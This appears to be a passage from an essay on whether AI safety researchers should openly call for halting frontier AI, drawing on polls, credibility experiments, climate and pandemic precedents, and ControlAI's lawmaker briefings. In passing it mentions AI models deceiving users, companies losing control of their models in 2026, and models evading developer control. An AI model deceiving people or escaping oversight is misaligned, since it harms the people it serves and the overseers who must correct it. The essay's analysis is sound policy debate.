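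The CBS News poll the same month found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were also hopeful about scientific advances. Support for a prohibition seems to depend on its conditions. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, so its wording deserves some caution.

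A researcher who says that AI is moving too fast is therefore agreeing with most Americans. If she says that governments should stop it, she is going further than most of them want, but they may still respect her, or may conclude that the danger is greater than they had thought. The polls measure opinions about AI, so finding out how listeners react to a blunt speaker would take an experiment.

Researchers who hold back usually worry more about officials than about the public, and officials' opinions are harder to survey. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, collected confidential responses from American national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had already reached the level at which they would no longer push to maintain American leadership in AI.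 They answered before the summer's incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, was sure the incidents would have affected the results.

These professionals did not necessarily share the campaigners' fears. In the full report, IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72 percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats, more than chose any other threat. Someone who fears misuse above all may want better defences rather than a halt. But the 61 percent figure makes it less likely that most such officials would find a candid warning absurd.

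### Who answered and what they meant by "stop"

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven took part. If 35 percent of participants wanted slower progress, they made up about 5 percent of everyone invited. The true share among all 20,000 could be anywhere from 5 to about 91 percent, depending on what the others thought. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes the extremes unlikely. But they could compare only characteristics they knew about people who didn't reply, and those didn't include whether someone was worried about AI.

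Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same extinction question that AI researchers were asked in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. Slight differences in wording and format, and more than two years of AI progress, may explain part of the gap, but people who spend an evening on this subject are also unusually worried about it. The same could be true of people who answer a long questionnaire about whether to stop AI.

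The surveys also differ in the strictest answer they allowed:

| Survey | Who answered | Strictest answer available | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Progress should be "much slower" | About 5 percent |
| UCL, 2024 | AI researchers | AI should not be developed as quickly as possible | 40 percent |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | American adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64 percent |
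| CBS News, 2026 | American adults | Stop development | Fewer than chose slowing |
| Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | Stop frontier development | More than half, counting those who chose slowing |

Even when a survey uses the word "stop", respondents may understand it differently. Some members of the public may take it to mean losing the chatbots they already use, which hardly any campaigner proposes. A researcher may take it to mean a permanent ban on AGI, or a halt to larger training runs that would leave most of her own work unaffected.

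Respondents also have to guess whether everyone else would stop too. A 2023 survey could have recorded Karnofsky as supporting a pause if it described a worldwide one, or opposing it if it described an American executive order. Company leaders attach similar conditions to their support. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

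The same paper recommended surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and how best to address them. It predicted contradictory answers and "no clear majority", but also some unexpected agreement between the two countries. Evidence that Chinese researchers would accept a halt could change the American answers, since many people oppose stopping because they assume China would continue.

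## Experiments and past cases on experts who hold back

Social scientists have tested how audiences react to outspoken experts by showing people fictional scientists, mostly climate scientists, who make weaker or stronger demands, and asking how credible each one seems. There are also real cases from climate science and the pandemic in which experts said less than they thought.

### What advocacy costs a scientist

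John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known of these experiments in 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed each of more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. In the mildest version, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or backed a specific measure.

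One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson seemed as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he described new evidence. His credibility fell only when he argued for building more nuclear plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. The researchers suspected that which policy scientists back matters more than whether they back one.

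If so, the risk to an AI researcher depends on how her audience already feels about her request. Calling for slower AI development in 2026 resembles Wilson's coal message, since most Americans want that. Calling for a stop has less support and is probably closer to his nuclear message, though even that did him little harm.

The experiment was a mild test, since participants never saw the interview and rated all the posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was an older white man, and the researchers who invented him thought that a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have less freedom to advocate. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light".

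Later experiments tested more confrontational behaviour. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed each participant profiles of two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist. Participants rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, whether the activism involved rallies or civil disobedience. The effects were small. The difference in the first experiment was about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly what would result if 56 percent of participants had rated the activist lower and 44 percent higher. The activist in that experiment was no less persuasive. In the second experiment, which involved civil disobedience, participants also trusted the activist's whole field less.

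Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, studied a situation closer to that of someone who wants an industry halted. They asked 2,856 Americans to read about a protest against oil and gas drilling, either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist joined it.

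| Experiment | What the scientist did | Comparison | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues, over 1,200 people | Backed emission cuts at coal plants | Reporting new evidence | No noticeable change |
| Kotcher and colleagues, same people | Backed new nuclear plants | Reporting new evidence | Slight loss |
| Thürmer and colleagues, 491 people | Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Giving public lectures and talking to the media | Slightly less competent |
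| Thürmer and colleagues, 636 people | Civil disobedience | Only teaching and research | Less competent, with less trust in the field |
| Dablander and colleagues, 2,856 people | Joined a protest against drilling | Only endorsing the protest | No loss |

The experiment by Dablander and colleagues had no version in which the scientist took no side, so it can't show whether endorsing the protest harmed the scientist. It did show that the endorsement achieved little, since readers supported drilling as much as before and did not like the activists any better. In the break-even calculation for speaking out, both the good done and the expected loss would be close to zero. But a short news item about a fictional scientist is a weak test of influence. An official may be more surprised when someone who trains frontier models recommends a halt, and so more likely to reconsider.

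The policy a scientist recommends also seems to affect their credibility. In an experiment that Thürmer and colleagues describe, climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion pieces suggesting education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation and mandates. A worldwide halt to AI would be among the strictest mandates anyone has proposed.

Open partisanship does more damage to credibility. In an online experiment with 3,700 American respondents and 135 journalists, academics who seemed politically neutral were the most credible, and those who posted stronger political views, on either side, lost more credibility. Support for restricting AI doesn't yet identify a researcher with one party, since both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have called for drastic measures. If one party adopted the cause, speaking out would probably hurt a researcher's credibility more.

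In surveys, most people welcome scientists who speak publicly. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, 83 percent of whom agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and many others took no position. Americans are more divided. In a survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 51 percent thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates, with 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans holding that view. These questions concerned scientists in general, and people may judge employees of a trillion-dollar company differently.

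### Advisers who don't follow their own advice

A researcher who calls for a halt while working at an AI company may be accused of hypocrisy. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied a similar problem among climate researchers, who often fly to conferences to discuss emissions. In two large online surveys, participants read a researcher's advice on saving energy and a description of the researcher's own carbon footprint. People were more likely to say they would follow the advice if the footprint was small, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016) reports that the effect on credibility was similar for male and female researchers.

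An AI researcher who wants every country to stop together can keep working until they do without breaking her own rule, as Bagiński and Buteau argued with a Cold War comparison. Her case differs from that of someone who tells others to fly less but flies often herself.

Audiences may not accept that distinction. In later experiments, Attari's team found that a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the researcher recommended, even though those policies would bind everyone and would work just as well however much the researcher flew. Researchers who cut their own emissions recovered most of their credibility. By analogy, an employee who resigns before calling for a halt might be more believable than one who stays, as long as people still think she knows the technology from the inside.

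The comparison may understate the employee's credibility. A climate researcher gives up nothing by telling other people to fly less, whereas an employee who asks for a halt is speaking against her own interests, and listeners might give that more weight than the apparent hypocrisy. Researchers could test this by attributing the same call for a halt to a current employee, a former employee and a university professor, then comparing how people react.

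### Whether radicals make moderates look reasonable

A division of labour between radicals and moderates works only if blunt campaigners don't harm the people making milder requests. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about an activist group whose goals and methods varied, then about a second, moderate group whose description stayed the same.

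In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood on meat trucks. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched or threw stones at the cars of oil company employees.

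Support for the moderate climate group was higher when the other group used radical methods, averaging 73 points when that group threw stones and 69 when it marched. The stone-throwing also made people somewhat more willing to act on the moderate group's behalf and made the moderates seem less extreme by contrast. Radical goals had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

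In the climate experiment, demanding an end to fossil fuels within a year while marching peacefully neither helped nor hurt the moderates. People who want AI development stopped also have a radical goal, and most of them pursue it peacefully, with letters, books and interviews. The result therefore counts against the idea that calls for a stop make AI testing laws look reasonable, but it should reassure those who fear that blunt colleagues will discredit them.

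Support for the animal rights group itself averaged 4.5 when it wanted better farms and 2.5 when it wanted to end animal farming. This difference is much larger than any loss of credibility in the experiments with scientists. It may be the best available estimate of how the public treats a group that wants to shut down an industry, but many participants presumably eat meat every day and would give up much more than AI users would if companies stopped training larger models.

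Simpson and colleagues warned that their design favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encourages contrast. The effect could also reverse if opponents convinced people that the groups were the same. Someone who promotes a testing law while hiding a preference for a halt runs this risk, because an opponent who discovered her view could truthfully say that she and the radicals want the same thing.

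### What openness does to trust

The experiments so far concern experts who ask for something, but Petersen and colleagues studied officials who had to decide how much to admit. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, they ran preregistered experiments during the pandemic with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine, and others read specific ones that disclosed its good or bad features.

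Petersen, Bor and colleagues reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) that disclosing drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Acceptance doesn't always drop. In a British experiment with 2,097 people, detailed information about vaccines, including trial results, had no significant effect on their intention to get vaccinated.

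Frankness had a downside for the health authorities because they wanted people to accept the vaccine. A researcher who wants a halt, by contrast, would be pleased if her warnings made people more reluctant about AI. The vaccine result applies better to a researcher who is promoting a testing law and must decide whether to add that it wouldn't be enough. By saying so, she might lose some votes for the law but gain trust for whatever she recommends next. If she never expects to ask for anything else, the trade may not be worth it to her.

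Experiments on messages about AI have mostly tested how the messages affect people's worries, not the speaker's reputation. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments tested headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms, or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms such as bias, which participants still worried about more.

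Those results count against one reason for holding back, the fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from more ordinary problems. We can learn little from them about how people would react to a call for a halt, because people can believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust the person who wants to ban it.

### Climate scientists who said less than they feared

A scientist can lose more than public credibility. *Advocacy*, a 2025 article based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, who are the only people able to judge whether a colleague's work is objective. None of the experiments above measured how colleagues, managers or funders react, so the best evidence about their reactions comes from what happened to particular scientists.

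In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued that scientists were holding back about a danger that might soon be impossible to reverse. He described testifying that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing as they had been. A lawyer for the car industry asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed with him. He couldn't, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in conversations and emails.

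Hansen gave two reasons for climate scientists' silence. Scientists worry more about crying wolf than about "fiddling while Rome burns", because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner. They also saw what happened to people who spoke out. After John Mercer suggested in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, Hansen noticed that scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative. After Hansen's own group published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund the group's research and specifically criticised the paper.

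Hansen's account closely resembles the one Leahy and Gabe gave in 2023 and has the same weakness, because both relied on private conversations with unnamed people. Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that scientists were being reticent. Colleagues also had other reasons to disagree with him, and BioEd Online reported that some were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with science's caution. Hansen did lose funding, but he ran the Goddard Institute until 2013 and became one of the world's best-known climate scientists.

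*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, offers better evidence that experts hold back. The researchers compared past projections with what happened and interviewed scientists who had worked on official assessments. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice also melted faster than the models had predicted. The researchers concluded from such cases that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

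Some interviewees confirmed this on the record. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the panel's reports, thought that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He suggested that colleagues had become cautious after seeing industry vilify Ben Santer, the lead author of a chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

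The pattern has exceptions and other possible causes. The IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea level rise. Models of the ice sheets left out important processes, so low projections could reflect what scientists couldn't yet calculate. Hansen could have overestimated the rise. He illustrated the danger with a calculation in which ice loss doubled every ten years and sea level rose by about five metres this century. In 2021 the IPCC's likely range under very high emissions was 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, which is well above its 2007 range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres but far below five metres.

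Brysse and colleagues trace these scientists' caution largely to the values of science, which reward restraint and demand stronger evidence for alarming claims than for reassuring ones. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argued that reticence is therefore more than a matter of style. Most of these scientists were probably not calculating how to keep their influence, unlike the researchers whom Leahy and Gabe described. An AI researcher may have absorbed the same habits of restraint, and so give a milder estimate of the danger than her evidence supports without intending to mislead anyone. Groups may be more prone to this, since Brysse and colleagues suspected that assessment panels were more cautious than their members. Soares made much the same complaint about the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*.

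#### A false alarm about the ozone layer

In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a government scientist spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. In 2011 an Arctic hole formed that was comparable to some over Antarctica.

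This case gives some support to the fear that an early call for a halt will use up goodwill, because the criticism was harsh and NASA became more cautious. But the warning also affected policy. About a week after the press release, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of 1995, several years ahead of schedule. The government was already under pressure to act, so the warning may only have brought the decision forward.

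NASA had made a forecast that everyone could check within three months. Someone who says that AI might kill everyone within ten years can't be proved wrong so soon, but critics can point out each year that nothing has happened. Stephen Schneider, another prominent climate scientist, raised the same worry in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial he wrote after a heat wave brought global warming to national attention. He feared that scientists would lose public interest and credibility after one cold, wet summer.

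#### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

In the same editorial, Schneider described a conflict he called a "double ethical bind". A scientist loyal to the scientific method must mention every doubt and qualification. But a scientist who also wants to make the world better has to reach the public, and a twenty-second television spot leaves no time for qualifications. He thought trying to change the world had its own ethical requirements, including openly admitting one's values.

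Schneider repeated the idea in a 1989 magazine interview that opponents quoted for decades. He said that to get media coverage, scientists have to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each of them must find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to him a sentence he had never said, that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that he had been criticising soundbite journalism, not recommending exaggeration.

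Schneider thought that trying to be effective tempted scientists to sound more certain and more alarmed than they were, whereas a reticent AI researcher tries to be effective by sounding less alarmed. His remedies still apply to AI researchers. He recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and write a series of works, from editorials to books, where anyone could find their full views. He also wanted them to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, but what to do about it is a choice about values.

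An AI researcher could follow this advice by giving a short interview about testing laws and publishing a longer statement about stopping AI. Few people may read the longer version, though, as with Christiano's post in 2023. Schneider's full quotation was available, but critics kept printing the shorter one.

### Masks and herd immunity

People who warn that experts lose trust by managing the public most often cite the pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, but that health workers needed them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, told *60 Minutes* that people should not be walking around with masks. He said that a mask might block a droplet but wouldn't give the protection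 people imagined, and that buying masks could create a shortage for those who needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings for everyone.

That June, Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet that health officials had been worried about the short supply of masks. Critics took this as a confession that he had lied. The record doesn't support them well, because he had already mentioned shortages in March and his private opinion seems to have matched his public one. In a February 2020 email, made public in 2021, he told a former health secretary that masks were really for infected people and that drugstore masks weren't very effective at keeping out the virus. Adams's message is easier to criticise, because he used a confident scientific claim to help with rationing. He could have asked people to leave masks for nurses without saying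 that masks didn't work.

Fauci's estimates of the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune before a disease stops spreading widely, are a clearer case of reticence. He put the figure at 60 to 70 percent early in the pandemic and as high as 85 percent by December 2020. He told *The New York Times* that month that he had moved the number partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear it. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had said 70 to 75 percent. When newer polls showed 60 percent or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He believed the true figure was between 70 and 90 percent, but he wasn't going to say 90.

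Fauci probably didn't lie on the traditional definition, since he thought each number was possible. But people who heard "70 to 75 percent" would have assumed it was his best estimate, when he had chosen it partly based on what he thought they could accept. A researcher reasons the same way if she thinks a halt is necessary but publicly asks for testing because she thinks that is all officials are ready to hear.

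Showing that these episodes destroyed trust is much harder. The Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in late April 2020, after the advice on masks had changed, compared with 84 percent that November and 76 percent in October 2024. Most of the decline therefore came after Fauci's December interview about herd immunity, but it also came after the start of the vaccination campaign and during bitter disputes about vaccine mandates and closed schools. Republicans lost much more confidence than Democrats, although both had heard the same advice. Polls by KFF, a health research organisation, show that Republicans' trust in Fauci himself had already fallen sharply by September 2020, so the interview can't have started that decline.

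A survey of people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines gives more direct but weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35 percent of 763 respondents said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91 percent blamed communication they couldn't understand, and a smaller share, 61 percent, felt that important information was missing. People aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds, and respondents who already distrusted the authorities may have been inclined to blame them.

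In a British online study, people read either a certain or an uncertain announcement about a vaccine, then read information that conflicted with it. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust and became less willing to be vaccinated. Fauci might therefore have lost less trust by giving his whole range, 70 to 90 percent, from the start.

An AI researcher who recommends a testing law without mentioning that she would prefer a halt faces a similar risk if her preference comes out later. She can reduce that risk by describing the law as one useful step, which is consistent with wanting more. If she has called the law sufficient, the disclosure will hurt her even if she makes it herself. Fauci himself told a reporter how he had chosen his numbers, and his case suggests that critics will quote such an admission more often than the reasons for it.

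## Reports from people who brief lawmakers

Fauci chose his numbers by guessing what the public was ready to hear. People who want to stop AI make similar guesses about lawmakers, and since 2023 several advocates have described what happened when they spoke bluntly. Their accounts include anecdotes that readers have to take on trust, counts of meetings and signatures, and a few exchanges that anyone can look up. Nearly all come from people who already believed that frankness works and who therefore have a reason to remember the meetings that went well.

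### A dinner and a book

Soares told the best-known anecdote in *A case for courage*, an essay MIRI published in 2025. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official their real fears about AI. The boldest reply was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares said the guests were surprised and have since been blunter at other meetings, with good results as far as he could tell.

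He did not name the official and said he wasn't free to share all the details. Even if his account of the dinner is accurate, it shows only that one official was more worried than the advisers were willing to sound. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most.

Soares also reported that before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to comment on it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Soares had expected a much worse response to a book that does not soften its message. But seven people is a very small sample. Even if it were random, the true share of such professionals who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 30 to 96 percent.

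Most elected officials the two men approached declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly when Soares wrote the essay. Lawmakers seem to practise strategic reticence too. But someone can praise the book because they find its warning important, without supporting the halt to AI development it recommends.

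### What SB 1047 sounded like

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. He had advised friends among its drafters to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The bill did neither, and he thinks politicians therefore took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed "artificial roadblocks" in the race with China, and J.D. Vance, who said regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". Soares suspects that the bill's mildness looked fishy, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

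Both politicians' remarks are documented, but neither quotation mentions SB 1047, and neither man had a vote on it. The bill also included a state computing cluster for researchers, which had nothing to do with catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a 2024 account from the supporters' side, says that a progressive nonprofit wanted the cluster and that somebody made a deal to combine the nonprofit's wish list with the safety rules. The combination may have made the bill look like ordinary industrial policy, whatever its sponsors said about extinction.

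One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson from the veto. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admitted that each of them had read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle the argument.

Shlegeris argued in the comments that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He could not think of anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, and certainly not the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at preventing extinction, rather than the same bill with harsher terms. He recalled telling the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would improve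 the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have changed his memory. He and Shlegeris may agree, then, that the bill as written had the better chance of passing in 2024. They disagree about whether a bluntly worded bill that fails can still do good by teaching people what the danger is.

Newsom's veto message gives little support to either theory. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. Events in 2025 favour the drafter more clearly. Scott Wiener, the senator who had sponsored SB 1047, returned with SB 53, which imposed weaker obligations and dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. SB 53 still plainly named a model evading its developer's control as one form of catastrophic risk, and Newsom signed it.

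The drafter later moved somewhat toward Soares's view, saying that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. But the drafter was still unsure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because the success of blunt language in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

Shlegeris thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed that this mattered, but said that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the releases that made AI's progress most obvious. He also credited the advocates who had spent two years presenting arguments and demonstrations to Congress. Officials would become more receptive over time under either explanation, so the trend doesn't show which one is correct.

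### ControlAI's briefings

The largest body of evidence on blunt briefings comes from ControlAI, which asks lawmakers to take a public position after a meeting. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes starting in Britain in late 2024 as one of the group's policy advisers. She wrote to parliamentarians without introductions and kept writing until they replied. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that if a company built something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it.

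She opens by handing over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement and its list of signatories, and lets the parliamentarian find the names of the scientists and company heads. If she began by saying herself that AI could cause extinction, listeners would ask her to prove it, and she doesn't have the authority to persuade them. She can be this blunt because experts were willing to sign the statement three years ago.

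García Martínez asks British parliamentarians to support a statement saying that leading scientists and company heads consider preventing extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The statement also calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. When ControlAI showed it to some MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez admits that at times she believed them. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

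The word did not frighten everyone away, which is good evidence against what people who knew Parliament well had predicted. Advisers who avoid the subject because they are sure lawmakers will recoil should be less sure after this, at least in Britain.

The campaign has grown since then. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives figures for Britain and the United States up to May 2026. Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) gives newer figures for Canada. Ishual is the pseudonym of the group's Canadian lead, a former safety researcher who has done the briefings there himself since July 2025. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives a total for four countries, including Germany.

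| Country | Briefings | Public supporters | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 160 meetings | 125 (93 at Westminster, 32 in the devolved legislatures) | 5 May 2026 | lgonza |
| Canada | More than 135 lawmakers, in over 200 briefings | More than 40 | 27 November 2026 | Ishual |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff in over 90 offices | Not given | May 2026 | lgonza |
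| All four countries | More than 400 lawmakers | More than 125 British and 30 Canadian | Summer 2026 | ControlAI |

Alfour used these British results to argue in February 2026 that the obstacle is ignorance. He thinks a campaign has to get lawmakers' attention, inform them, persuade them and then give them something to do. He considers persuasion the easiest of these tasks because people already care about staying alive. He said policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. He recommended that organisations stop worrying about the Overton window until they had informed everyone.

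Other advocates report ignorance among officials. *Best practices already exist* says that people in charge of AI in a government don't know what a jailbreak is (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). The post argues that a crisis won't help if officials can't understand it. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to.

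### What a campaigner's own figures can show

Alfour's critics did not dispute that lawmakers had signed. One critic counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters; the other supporters sat in the Lords or the devolved legislatures. He looked up five of the 35 at random and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or comments about deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. He also pointed to another motion critical of AI that 33 MPs had signed that month, and concluded that 35 signatures were not hard to get. Alfour answered that the critic had ignored the briefings themselves and two January debates in the House of Lords, one of them on a possible international moratorium. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but did not find them impressive either, because the Lords debate several subjects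 every working day.

lgonza tried to settle the matter by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and judged its recruitment to be at or near the top. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, has won about 45 parliamentarians a year, whereas ControlAI won 125 in sixteen months with about three people doing the briefings. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it began with wealthy backers and a sympathetic press. lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and says so. The comparison measures how quickly people sign, which is only part of what matters, because the campaigns asked for very different commitments.

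The totals also don't clearly show what persuaded people. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, up from about a third in roughly the first six months. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so dozens of supporters probably signed without a meeting. This fits García Martínez's account, in which the first ten signatures were the hardest. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, much as Granovetter's model would predict.

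She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but new signatures had slowed. The campaign grew from roughly two dozen signatures in May 2025 to 100 in December, about eleven a month, and then added about five a month until May 2026. The most sympathetic politicians may have signed first, or staff may have moved on to harder requests. She also credits two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

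The greatest weakness of these figures is the lack of a comparison group. Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute briefing are more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and nobody knows how many of the same people would have signed after a briefing about bioweapons. ControlAI could find out by choosing one of two pitches at random for each briefing and making the same request afterward. With 80 briefings for each pitch, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more, but that would still be better evidence than anyone has now.

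The British statement also asks for less than ControlAI wants, since it calls for binding regulation and doesn't mention the group's goal of prohibiting superintelligence. García Martínez says that as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, her team could talk to them more directly about prohibition. So the best-known blunt campaign was at first direct mainly about the danger, and its initial request was modest.

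Supporters can want quite different things as a result. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that success for her would include both formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports a more demanding request in September, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. That is a considerable number for a proposal that advisers had recently called unmentionable. But the government said a ban was not the right approach.

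This refusal is a problem for Alfour's claim that persuasion is easy. One commenter had told him that ignorance might be the obstacle to signing a statement, but that passing a law that costs companies a lot of money requires real persuasion. Ministers also met with industry or its supporters about AI at least 530 times over fifteen months, by lgonza's count, and with ControlAI about once.

### Why some advisers talk about bioweapons

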